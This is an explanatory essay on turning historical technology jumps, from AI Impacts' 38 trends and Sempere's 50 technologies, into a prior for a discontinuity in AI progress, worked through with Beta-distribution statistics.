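# From a handful of historical technology jumps to a probability for a new trend

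## Technology jumps and the probability question

A technological discontinuity is a single advance that puts some measure of progress years ahead of its past trend. The atomic bomb, the standard example, released about two thousand times as much energy per pound as the strongest explosive before it. The main collection of such cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, kept adding to the collection until 2020, when it included ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The group wanted a baseline for AI. The share of technologies that have had jumps of that size can serve as a first guess at the chance that AI capability will jump too.

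Estimating the probability of a jump in a trend nobody has observed yet, such as the future course of AI capability, means dividing the roughly ten known jumps by a count of past trends. It is far from obvious which trends to count, or how much to trust a fraction built from so few cases.

Forecasters care about the answer mainly because of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. They describe a takeoff by its speed and by whether it includes a discontinuity. A fast takeoff need not include one, since a steep trend can carry AI a long way in two years without any single advance departing from the trend. AI Impacts argues that a large discontinuity would make advanced AI more likely to arrive sooner than predicted, to shift power on a large scale and to be dangerous. It would also make questions about preparation and warning signs more important to study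 than the date at which present trends reach human level.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The unit is years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a small worked example. Five years ago the record for some technology stood at 600 units, and it had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have needed 100 years at the old rate, and only five years went by, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. In general, for a trend that rises in a straight line:

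size = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

For an exponential trend, which grows by a constant percentage, the first term becomes the natural logarithm of (new record ÷ old record), divided by the growth rate. The trend's shape affects the answer. If the 600-unit record had been growing exponentially at a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at that level, the same leap to 800 would come to about 81 years.

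Researchers at AI Impacts make that choice by eye. They treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, pick the stretch of history that seems relevant, and take the average rate between its first and last points. They usually conclude that a faster trend has begun only after two jumps in a row. They subtract the elapsed time when measuring a jump, so if a record stands for a century and the next one only returns progress to the old trend, the jump gets a score of zero.

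A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" in this scheme and one of at least 100 years is "large", so the 95-year example falls just short of large. To make the list of ten, an event must be both large and "robust", meaning that Katja Grace, one of the project's main authors, judged it to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the less clear the past trend is, the bigger a jump must be for her to call it robust.

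This filter excludes some very large jumps. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*, four bridges were more than a century ahead of the earlier trend, including the Great Suspension Bridge of 1834, which was 403 years ahead. Grace accepts only the George Washington Bridge, at 132 years, because the record is so uneven that no other span looks clearly out of line to her. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built. Grace does not count that jump as robust either, though it is larger than any on the final list. She expects some mistakes, and would not be surprised if one or two entries in the list of ten changed, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

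### The ten events

The table lists Grace's ten events, with sizes from AI Impacts' project page and its studies of the separate trends.

| Event | Date | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | 416 (tonnage), 407 (displacement) |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
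| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made means | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic, for passengers and for military payloads | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight, relative to TNT | about 7,000 |
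| First intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The largest of these is nearly seventy times the smallest. But a jump's size in years of progress depends on how slow the earlier trend was, as well as on how far the technology advanced. The Pyramid of Djoser raised the height record from 13 metres to 62.5, slightly less than a fivefold gain, while nuclear weapons raised explosive power by weight from about 2 times that of TNT to about 4,500 times. The pyramid ranks higher because the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, and at that rate almost any real advance equals millennia of progress. On a fast trend, even a huge jump can equal only a few years. A measure that doubles every year would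 have to jump ahead of its trend by a factor of 2 to the power 100, a 31-digit number, to count as a large discontinuity.

The result for the *Great Eastern* depends more on the assumed trend than that of any other entry. No long record exists for ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares this civilian steamship with the Royal Navy's largest warships. On an exponential trend, the ship was about 400 years early. But warship sizes fit a hyperbola fairly well, a curve that steepens until it goes to infinity, in this case around 1869. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by displacement. These figures could hardly have been larger, since the curve allows for ships of any size a decade or so later. Nuño Sempere's separate investigation, *Discontinuous Progress*, uses length instead and puts the ship about 40 years early.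 The ship is therefore a large or a moderate discontinuity, depending on the curve and the dimension measured.

The causes have even less in common than the sizes. Some of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold in a quantity other than the one on the graph. Ships held the Atlantic speed record until aircraft could cover the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. By 1919, when Alcock and Brown managed it, aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, and all of that progress showed up in the record at once. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at 351 years. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft would have beaten the ships' trend by about six years if it had had the range. The ICBM is a purer case, because a missile that flies unpowered for most of its course has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at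 all. The first one to cross was therefore bound to beat the record set by propeller aircraft by a wide margin.

Whether the transatlantic telegraph counts as a jump in message speed depends heavily on how one measures speed. Until 1858 every message crossed by ship, which took over a week. The first cable needed about 16 hours for 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", and its researchers expected such a narrow measure to make a jump more likely. The choice of measure also matters for nuclear weapons. They tapped a new source of energy, and nothing else comes close to their explosive power by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear progress in explosive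 power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is thin. An extra bomb in 1946 cost roughly $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,000 for a ton of TNT in 1920.

Other jumps seem to have happened more because somebody wanted them than because they had just become possible. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and Grace's best explanation for its size is that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. She suspects that a gun like the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, had been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory of how stiff a long deck needs to be, but a crossing at that site was also unusually valuable. Its span was almost double that of its largest predecessor, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers'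 page *George Washington Bridge*.

The superconductor jump belongs to basic science. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin until 1986, when physicists found a ceramic that superconducted at that temperature. A year later, a related material did so above 90 kelvin. The jump also started a faster trend, as the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7. The Pyramid of Djoser likewise began a run of five record-height pyramids in about a century, but after that nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

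Grace points out that someone watching both aircraft and rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the ICBM jump, because rocket speeds were climbing faster and the speed needed to cross an ocean follows from physics. A historical frequency of jumps is most useful to a forecaster who lacks that sort of knowledge about the case at hand.

### From a count to a probability

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a set of past cases, which a forecaster uses as a first estimate for a new case. The set of cases is the reference class, and AI capability fits into more than one. One class is all 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, of which 12 contained a large robust discontinuity. A narrower class is the two AI trends in that collection, the rating of the best chess program and the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling images. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either.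 The narrower class resembles the new case much more closely, but two cases are too few to conclude that AI never jumps.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to use a small count without treating the observed frequency as the probability. A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability they hold before considering some evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability they hold afterwards. If they first update on the history of bridges and explosives, their posterior from that history becomes their prior when they consider evidence about AI itself. AI Impacts intended its counts to be used in this two-step way.

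Before pooling the trends into one count, the forecaster has to judge them exchangeable. This means that, knowing only how many trends contain jumps, the forecaster considers every assignment of those jumps to trends equally probable. Someone who thinks a jump is more likely in ship size than in chess ratings does not judge the two exchangeable, and AI Impacts did find jumps far more often in some types of trend than in others. If the forecaster does judge the trends exchangeable, and would still do so however many more were added, they can reason as if every trend had the same unknown chance *p* of containing a jump.

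A Beta distribution is a convenient way to write down beliefs about *p*. Beta(*a*, *b*) spreads belief over the values from 0 to 1 in proportion to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1), and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). One can think of *a* and *b* as imaginary earlier trends, *a* of them with a jump and *b* without. Now suppose that *y* out of *n* real trends contain a jump. The probability of that result is proportional to *p*^*y* × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*y*). Multiplying the two expressions gives another Beta distribution, in which *a* + *y* replaces *a* and *b* + *n* − *y* replaces *b*. The mean of this posterior is

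(*a* + *y*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

and it is also the probability that the next trend contains a jump. It always lies between the prior mean and the observed share, and the observed share gets a weight of *n*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

With only two AI trends, neither of which had a jump, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A forecaster who starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of *p* as equally likely, gets (1 + 0)/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25%. One who starts with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, gets 1/12, or about 8%. Their estimates differ by a factor of three because two trends are too few to outweigh either prior, which carries half the weight in the first estimate and five sixths in the second. With no jumps in twenty trends, the estimates would be 4.5% and 3.3%, and the choice of prior would matter much less.

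The formula also treats every trend as a separate piece of evidence. The 1919 flight set records for both passengers and military payloads, so it counts as two trends with a jump, even though one aeroplane set both records.

A prior also can't correct for how the trends were selected. AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and looking through image searches for abrupt graphs. It then investigated the promising ones that had usable data. Because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, it calls the frequency it found at best an upper bound on the frequency in technological trends generally. It also examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps there, which would make its frequency too low. The sample isn't the right comparison for AI, even though people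 suspect that AI will jump too, because suggestions of past jumps were made in hindsight. For example, the people who suggested the *Great Eastern* already knew how large the ship had turned out to be.

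## The AI Impacts count: 12 of 38 trends

AI Impacts found a large robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, or 32%. This is the most direct base rate in the collection for a new trend. But AI Impacts also counted areas, events and separate discontinuities, and the choice of count affects both the estimate and how far one should trust it.

The trends fall into about 21 areas of technology, since some areas have several measures, such as structure height, which has four. The table below gives the counts for each class of discontinuity, including the 15 robust events that Grace reports.

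| | All, 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of the 38 trends with at least one | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Ten events produced 14 large robust discontinuities because one event can break several records at once. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, in AI Impacts' trends for the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure ever built and the tallest freestanding structure still standing. The *Great Eastern* accounts for two, in tonnage and displacement, the 1919 flight for two, and the other seven events for one each. The 14 discontinuities fall in only 12 trends because two trends contain two each. Both telegraph cables appear in the message-speed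 trend, and the 1919 flight and the ICBM both appear in the military trend.

So what is the sample size? It could be 38, 21 or 10, and each has something wrong with it.

The number of trends depends on how many measures a researcher defines. AI Impacts lists eight ways to measure progress in cotton ginning, from the amount a machine can gin per minute in a laboratory to the number of injured workers, and each could have been a separate trend. This is why Grace finds the absolute number of events more interesting than the number of discontinuities. A new way to measure explosives can add a discontinuity without adding another event like the atomic bomb.

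The ten events don't give a rate, because nobody has a list of all the events that might have been jumps. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, identified only as Nicholas, complained in 2020 that the discontinuities had "no clear denominator". The case studies had convinced him that jumps can happen, but he wanted to know how often. The main reason to use trends is that they do have a denominator.

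AI Impacts tried to exclude near-duplicates. If explosive power per gram has a jump, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb will probably have one too, so the researchers avoided measures that similar to a known case. They seem to have applied this rule loosely to buildings. The records for the tallest structure and the tallest freestanding structure are the same until 1954, when masts held up by guy wires took the overall lead, so including both trends counts any ancient jump twice.

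### The interval around 32%

Suppose for now that the 38 trends are independent. A forecaster who wants the prior to have little influence can start with Beta(0.5, 0.5), which counts as much as one observed trend. Adding 12 trends with a jump and 26 without gives Beta(12.5, 26.5). The mean is 12.5/39, or 32%, and 95% of the probability lies between roughly 19% and 47%.

The prior matters much less here than it did with the two AI trends. A Beta(1, 1) prior gives 13/40, or about 33%, and even Beta(1, 9), whose mean is 10%, gives 13/48, or 27%.

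The interval is wide, but it accounts only for chance in a sample of 38. It assumes that the new trend comes from the same population as the old ones, although AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumpy trends and therefore treats its frequency as an upper bound. It also assumes that every classification is correct and that all trends share one rate, although some types of trend jumped far more often than others.

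Mistakes in classification could matter a lot, because a single event can change the status of several trends. If one accepts the hyperbolic curve for the *Great Eastern*, two trends lose their only large robust jump and the count falls to 10 of 38, or 26%. Grace allows for one or two changes to her list, and removing both the ship and the Pyramid of Djoser would reduce the count to 7 of 38, or 18%, which is about the bottom of the interval. Those two removals would have the largest effect, since removing most of the other events would lower the count by only one. Counting every large jump, whether or not Grace judged it robust, gives 15 of 38, or 39%.

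The 32% also doesn't apply to a fixed period. AI Impacts had two years of competition data before the ImageNet result it tested and 34 years of chess ratings, while its structure heights go back more than eleven thousand years. Each smooth trend counts as one trend without a jump, even though eleven thousand years offer far more chances for one. The 32% is therefore the chance that a trend like these has a jump somewhere in the period the researchers examined, not the chance of a jump in the next decade.

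### Related trends and related events

Four of the ten events come from three trends in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, for passengers, messages and military payloads. These trends share most of their history. Until 1858 a message could cross only as fast as the ship carrying it, so AI Impacts uses the same data for messages and passengers up to then. Weapons travelled at the speed of a piloted vehicle until long-range missiles appeared in the late 1950s, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*.

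As a result, the same error or fluke can appear in several trends. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was much faster than his unusually slow first one, and it appears in all three trends as a jump of 1,465 years. AI Impacts thinks the causes were mostly non-technological. Crossing times vary, the crew had learned from the first trip, and they knew where they were going. Grace leaves this jump off her list of robust ones, so it doesn't affect the 12 of 38, but it adds three to the count of large discontinuities.

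The two telegraph cables are also closely related, which makes them hard to treat as independent draws from the history of technology. The first failed within weeks, and a second one was not working until eight years later. Grace notes that Cyrus West Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, putting in his own money and forming new companies when earlier ones failed.

The *Great Eastern* laid the second cable, but Grace doubts that one jump helped cause the other. She hasn't heard that anyone built the ship with cables in mind, and since the first cable was laid without it, a ship that size was probably not essential for the second. She does suggest a possible common cause, that the period may have been unusually good for lone enthusiasts with expensive ideas. If so, the three jumps between 1858 and 1866 partly reflect the same favourable conditions, and a forecaster should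 count them as somewhat less than three pieces of evidence.

One can also group the events by the kind of cause. In the Alignment Newsletter, Nicholas sets aside the George Washington Bridge, which puzzles him, and sorts the other nine:

- The Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were big efforts at something few others were trying to do.
- The 1919 flight and the ICBM were threshold effects of the width of the Atlantic.
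- The two cables, nuclear weapons and the superconductor were technological breakthroughs that led to more investment and faster progress.

He considers the breakthroughs most relevant to AI. Rohin Shah, who edits the newsletter, agrees, but points out that each involved a radically new technology. Shah thinks this is unlikely for AI if progress comes mainly from more computing power. A forecaster who accepts this grouping has four relevant events, two of which are Field's cables.

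### The effective number of trends

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in related groups, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of trends in an area, and the correlation *ρ* measures how similar outcomes are within an area. At *ρ* = 0, knowing that one trend jumped doesn't help predict whether another in the same area did, and at *ρ* = 1 all trends in an area have the same outcome. Dividing the number of trends by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trends that would be equally informative.

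With 38 trends in 21 areas, *m* is about 1.81. At *ρ* = 0.5 the design effect is 1.40 and the effective sample is about 27 trends. At *ρ* = 1 the effective sample is 21, one for each area. If the share of trends with a jump stays at 12 in 38, the correction moderately widens the 95% interval, from 19–47% to about 17–50% with 27 effective trends and 15–53% with 21.

Outcomes within areas mostly agree, which suggests that the correlation *ρ* is well above zero, and 0.5 seems a fair guess. None of the three particle accelerator measures had a jump, nor did any of the three measures of telecommunications performance. Both ship measures and three of the four height measures had one. Explosives are split, with a jump in power by weight but no clear one in power per dollar.

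Even *ρ* = 1 doesn't account for all the dependence, because the list of 21 areas counts the three Atlantic trends as three separate areas. Merging them leaves 19 areas. The formula also assumes that each area has about the same number of trends, but some have four and many have one. This unevenness reduces the effective sample further than the average number of trends per area suggests.

A cruder approach is to count areas instead of trends. Large robust jumps occurred in nine of the 21 areas (43%): structure heights, ship size, the three Atlantic areas, bridges, altitude, explosives and superconductors. Merging the Atlantic areas into one gives 7 of 19 (37%), with an interval of about 18% to 59% under the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

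Removing duplicates raises the estimate, even though the pyramid alone supplied three of the 12 trends, because merging duplicates in every area removes more trends without a jump than trends with one. Removing them only where there was a jump would take out two height trends and one ship trend, leaving 9 of 35, or 26%. That would be inconsistent, since the three accelerator measures also overlap. A drawback of counting by area is that an area counts as having a jump if any of its measures did, so the more measures a researcher tries, the more likely the area is to qualify.

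### Do jumps repeat within a trend?

AI Impacts asked whether a trend that has already jumped is more likely to jump again. For large robust jumps, there is no sign that it is. If the 14 jumps were distributed at random among the 38 trends, we would expect about two trends to have more than one, and exactly two did.

This comparison is biased against repeat jumps, though. After a jump, it is often unclear where the trend should go next, so a second jump is less likely to qualify as robust. For this reason, Grace excludes the Meidum Pyramid, which came about 40 years after the Pyramid of Djoser and was roughly 1,000 years ahead of the trend.

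The jumps do cluster in certain trends if we include the smaller and less certain ones. Scattering all 88 at random would leave about four trends with none, but 18 had none, and the four height trends alone had 25. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a sign of further fast progress, and the 88 discontinuities provide much less evidence than 88 independent observations would.

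### Rates per year, per record and per unit of progress

A ten-year forecast needs a rate, and AI Impacts published several. The table lists them with the share of trends that jumped and, where possible, converts them into the chance that a new trend will jump within ten years.

| Unit | Published figure | Chance of a jump within ten years | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 32% | No conversion without a standard length of history | Share of trends with a jump anywhere in the period examined |
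| Year, averaging the trends' own rates | 0.1% | About 1% | Yearly rate in a typical trend |
| Year, pooling all years | 0.02% | About 0.2% | Yearly rate in a year picked at random from all the records |
| New data point | 1.4% | 13% with ten new records, 25% with twenty | Share of recorded advances that are jumps |
| Progress | 14% | No conversion | Share of total progress that came in jumps |

The conversions all assume that each year or record has the same independent chance *r* of bringing a jump, so the probability of at least one jump in *k* years or records is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. For ten records at 1.4% each, that is 1 − 0.986^10, or 13%.

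These figures range from 0.2% to 25%, a factor of more than a hundred, and they all come from the same 38 trends.

### Why the two yearly rates differ

AI Impacts gives two estimates of the hazard, which is the yearly probability of a jump in a trend that someone is watching. The 0.1% estimate is the average of the trends' individual rates of jumps per year. It leaves out trends where the comparison made little sense, such as those where AI Impacts had looked at only one development. The 0.02% estimate is the total number of jumps across all the trends divided by the total number of years.

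For example, if one trend has one jump in 50 years and another has one in 5,000 years, their rates are 2% and 0.02% a year, which average to about 1%. Pooling them gives two jumps in 5,050 years, or about 0.04% a year. Averaging weights the trends equally, but pooling weights them by length, so the 5,000-year trend almost completely determines the pooled rate.

The long trends in this collection are those for structure heights. Three of them each cover more than eleven thousand years and contain a single large robust jump, which comes from the same pyramid in all three. AI Impacts warns that its pooled rate depends heavily on how often one includes thousands of poorly documented early years.

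It does not state which class of discontinuity the 0.02% covers, but arithmetic suggests the large robust ones. Fourteen of those at 0.02% a year imply about 70,000 years of records, and the three height trends would supply about half of that. If the figure covered all 88 discontinuities, it would imply 440,000 years, or an average of more than 11,000 years per trend, including chess programs. If it covered the 20 robust discontinuities of any size, it would imply 100,000 years, which is harder to rule out.

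The average of the trends' own rates has the opposite weakness, because a short trend with a jump can raise it a lot. AI Impacts looked for jumps in message speed only in 1492–1493 and 1841–1928, because its data for the years between were too patchy. It found two jumps, both from cables, in those 88 or so years, which is a rate of 2.3% a year. Over the whole period from 1492 to 1928, the rate is less than 0.5% a year, and neither way of counting is obviously wrong.

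The pooled rate is almost certainly too low for a modern trend. Eleven of the 14 large robust discontinuities happened after 1800, all but the pyramid's three. Even if AI Impacts had tracked all 38 trends for the full 220 years from 1800 to 2020, the rate would be 11 jumps in 8,360 trend-years, or 0.13% a year. It tracked many of them for much less time. With an average of 100 years per trend, the rate would be 0.29% a year, or about 3% over ten years.

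Some of this concentration may come from better data, as Grace says, because researchers can't identify a jump without a good record of what came before it. But a forecaster watching a present-day trend would also have good data. Grace sees no obvious rise in the rate of discontinuities since 1800, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. So 1% to 3% per decade seems to fit the yearly evidence better than 0.2%, though the trends came from a search for jumps.

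### Why the rate per record is so much higher

A 1.4% chance of a jump per data point and a 0.1% chance per year imply about one new data point every 14 years. The comparison is rough because both figures are averages over very different trends, but it explains most of the gap. A new trend with ten records in ten years is adding them perhaps 14 times as fast as the historical trends did, so the calculation gives it a correspondingly larger chance of a jump.

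That would be reasonable if every improvement were equally likely to be a huge one, however quickly the improvements came. This is somewhat plausible, because a field that tries many new designs a year has more chances to find an extraordinary one than a field that tries one per generation.

But a hundred years of progress is an enormous amount on a fast trend. The 1.4% comes largely from slow trends, so it probably overstates the chance for each record in a fast one.

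The number of records also depends partly on how often the data were recorded. AI Impacts has book production at intervals of 50 or 100 years and chess ratings at the end of each year. Monthly chess ratings would give up to twelve times as many data points, each covering a smaller step, but no more jumps. At 1.4% per record, a trend with a new record every month would have an 82% chance of a large robust jump within ten years. That figure is not credible, because the rate per record is usable only if the new trend's records are about as far apart, and as different from one another, as those in the old trends.

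The figure is higher, at 4.9% per data point, for trends with at least one large robust jump. It can't serve as an estimate for a new trend, because we would first have to know that the trend contains such a jump.

### What 14% of progress means

The 14% is the share of each trend's total progress that arrived in large robust jumps, averaged over the trends. Grace describes it as the chance that a given level of progress came about in such a jump. This is like picking a level at random between a record's lowest and highest points and checking whether the record passed it in a jump. The figure suits someone who cares whether a technology reaches a particular level abruptly, because the number of years or records along the way doesn't matter for that question.

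The share of progress that came in jumps depends on both how common jumps are and how big they are, so it can't be converted into the chance of a jump. Suppose that 14 trends in 100 consist entirely of one jump and the other 86 are smooth. On average, 14% of a trend's progress comes in jumps. Now suppose that all 100 trends have a jump, each making up 14% of the trend's progress. The average is still 14%, but every trend has a jump. The figure also doesn't include time, so it can't give the probability of a jump in a given decade.

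In AI Impacts' data, jumps made up 38% of progress in the trends that had at least one. About a third of the trends had a jump, which roughly accounts for the average of 14% across all trends.

The share varies widely between individual trends. If the record for explosive power by weight stops at the first nuclear weapons, they account for more than 99.9% of the progress. The Pyramid of Djoser added 49.5 metres to a height record that has risen from 5 metres to almost 830 overall, which is only 6% of the progress. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, it accounts for 31%. The choice of scale happens to matter little for the average over all trends, which AI Impacts puts at 16% on the logarithmic scale. But anyone applying the figure to a particular threshold first needs to decide which scale makes sense for it and how far the trend is likely to run.

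### Grace's change of mind in 2020

These results made Grace think that discontinuities, especially large ones, are more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, had called jumps of more than about ten years rare, based on around five verified examples and several likely ones. By 2020 AI Impacts had collected 63 jumps of at least ten years, 15 of them robust.

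Her main reason is that the team found more jumps as the search went on. At first, few suggestions were promising, and many of the suggested jumps turned out on inspection not to be jumps, which she took as a sign that there weren't many to find. Later, better suggestions came in, and the researchers also came across many discontinuities where they hadn't particularly been looking for them. Grace concluded that there were some to find and that the team had not been very good at finding them.

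Grace's other reason is that the later, more systematic method picks up jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph. She is less sure how important these are and labels them non-robust, so they raise the count of all discontinuities but don't affect the 12 of 38.

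## Nuño Sempere's prior from 50 technologies

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its figure of 32% of trends can't show how common jumps are in technology generally. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had the same problem in his case studies, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Someone had suggested the *Great Eastern* to him because it was surprising, which made it a poor guide to base rates. He thought that going through one of Wikipedia's lists of engineering or science fields might work better.

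In 2020, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) answered yes for 19 technologies, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He also graded the size of each plausible jump.

| Size of jump | Number | Technologies |
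|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 | Aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, automobile, transistor, polymerase chain reaction (PCR, a way to copy DNA) |
| Medium | 9 | Cryptography, glass, rail, water supply and sanitation, diesel car, automation, television, steam engine, timekeeping |
| Small | 11 | Cycling, furniture, robotics, candles, sound recording, submarines, batteries, multitrack recording, paper, telescopes, wind power |
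| Probably none | 18 | Ceramics, film, photography, telephones, condoms, roller coasters and twelve others |

The advantage of the list is that Wikipedia's editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it. Sempere grants that they may have favoured familiar technologies and the English-speaking world. They may also have been more likely to write histories of technologies that became important, which would favour the ones that jumped. On the other hand, the list includes perpetual motion machines, which he marks as a "no" because none work.

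Sempere looks at whole technologies rather than trends in one measure, so a jump in any respect can count. The automobile qualifies because of how fast Ford could build cars, and aluminium because of its price. He chose this approach because a prior for all discontinuities should include the ones nobody has numbers for. But it leaves "big" without a threshold like AI Impacts' hundred years. Glass gets only a "medium", although machines cut the cost of making a gross of bottles from $1.80 to 10 or 12 cents. Radar gets a "big" because it developed extremely fast during the Second World War.

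### From 24% to 8%

Twelve big jumps in 50 technologies gives a rate of 24%. Sempere later cited this figure in a 2021 debate in which others were using 5%. With the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior as before, the 95% interval is about 14% to 37%.

To compare this with AI Impacts' count, he assumes that a third of his twelve would prove large and robust under more thorough study, a fraction he rounds from AI Impacts' 32%. That leaves 4 of 50, or 8%. If those four were actually counted rather than assumed, the interval would be about 3% to 18%.

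The four technologies are an estimate, since nobody identified them individually, and the interval ignores the uncertainty about the one-third share behind that estimate. The probability would be about 5% if only a fifth of the twelve passed the robustness test, and 16% if two thirds did. Sempere suspects that the test is too strict, because it removes jumps that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data. His example is the fall in book prices after the European printing press, which AI Impacts does not class as large and robust. He uses a round 10%.

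### The reply from AI Impacts

A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high. The researcher explained that the 32% is the share of strong candidates that turned out to have a large robust jump, where strong candidates are suggestions that still looked promising after cursory research. Sempere's quick reading corresponds roughly to an earlier step in the selection process, which is estimating the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates.

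If that is right, it makes sense to multiply the two shares, and 24% × 32% is about 8%. The match is only rough because AI Impacts counted trends, while Sempere counted technologies.

Sempere could also check some of the labels, since AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as big and the eighth as a "maybe" of medium size. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Leaving out the "maybe" gives 3 of 7, which Sempere puts at 42% (43% would be closer), so a third may be too low. At that rate, about five of the twelve big jumps would be discontinuities, or 10% of the 50 technologies.

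The overlap also gives rough bounds. AI Impacts had checked seven of Sempere's twelve big jumps and confirmed three as large and robust. If its verdicts are correct, the total is between three and eight, depending on the five it hadn't checked, or 6% to 16% of the 50 technologies. This range excludes any jumps Sempere overlooked in the other 38.

Sempere answered that eight cases can't show much. If the true confirmation rate were 32%, the chance of exactly two confirmations in eight would be 28% and the chance of exactly three would be 27%. He took the result only as a sign that he was in the right area. The check is weak, because confirmation rates of 15% and 65% would each produce exactly three in eight about 8% of the time. Multiplying the 24% by those rates gives 4% and 16%. The eight also weren't a random sample of the 50, given how AI Impacts chose its cases.

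### Broad fields and narrow ones

The researcher's other point was that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are very broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad field contains many technologies, so most broad fields might contain at least one jump even if jumps are rare. The rate for fields could therefore be much higher than the rate for a single technology.

Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, tested this by sorting his list into 21 broad fields and 29 narrower ones, partly by asking whether each had more than one broad subcategory and partly by intuition. Big jumps occurred in 5 of the broad fields and 7 of the narrower ones, or 24% of each group. If each broad field consisted of three independent narrow technologies, each with a 24% chance of a big jump, we would expect about 12 of the 21 broad fields to have had one.

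Medium jumps fit the researcher's idea better, occurring in 6 of the 21 technologies in broad fields and 3 of the 29 in narrow ones. But if the nine medium jumps were distributed at random, six or more would fall in the broad group about one time in ten. Sempere also suggests that breadth might not raise the rate, because a jump in one subfield moves the whole field less and because it may be harder to improve aviation by 1% than candle making.

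The researcher thought it plausible that AI is best treated as one of the broad fields, because the jumps on Sempere's list mostly changed their whole field. The 42% would then be "about right" for AI. I think this goes too far, because of how the technologies were selected rather than how broad a field AI is. The 42% describes technologies that had already made it onto a list of strong candidates, so applying it to AI assumes that AI would have made the list too. The researcher was unsure about the approach for a different reason, which is that many jumps within a broad field don't matter for safety. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer seems harmless, while one in predicting geopolitics seems more worrying.

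### How much wrong labels matter

Suppose that a true share *t* of technologies had a big jump. Sempere wrongly labels some share *f* of the technologies without a jump as big (the false-positive rate) and overlooks some share *m* of those with one (the miss rate). The share he labels big should then be about

labelled share = *t* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*) × *f*

and solving for the true rate gives

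*t* = (labelled share − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*)

The table applies this to his 24%.

| False-positive rate | No misses | 20% missed | 40% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 30% | 40% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| 10% | 16% | 20% | 28% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 10% |

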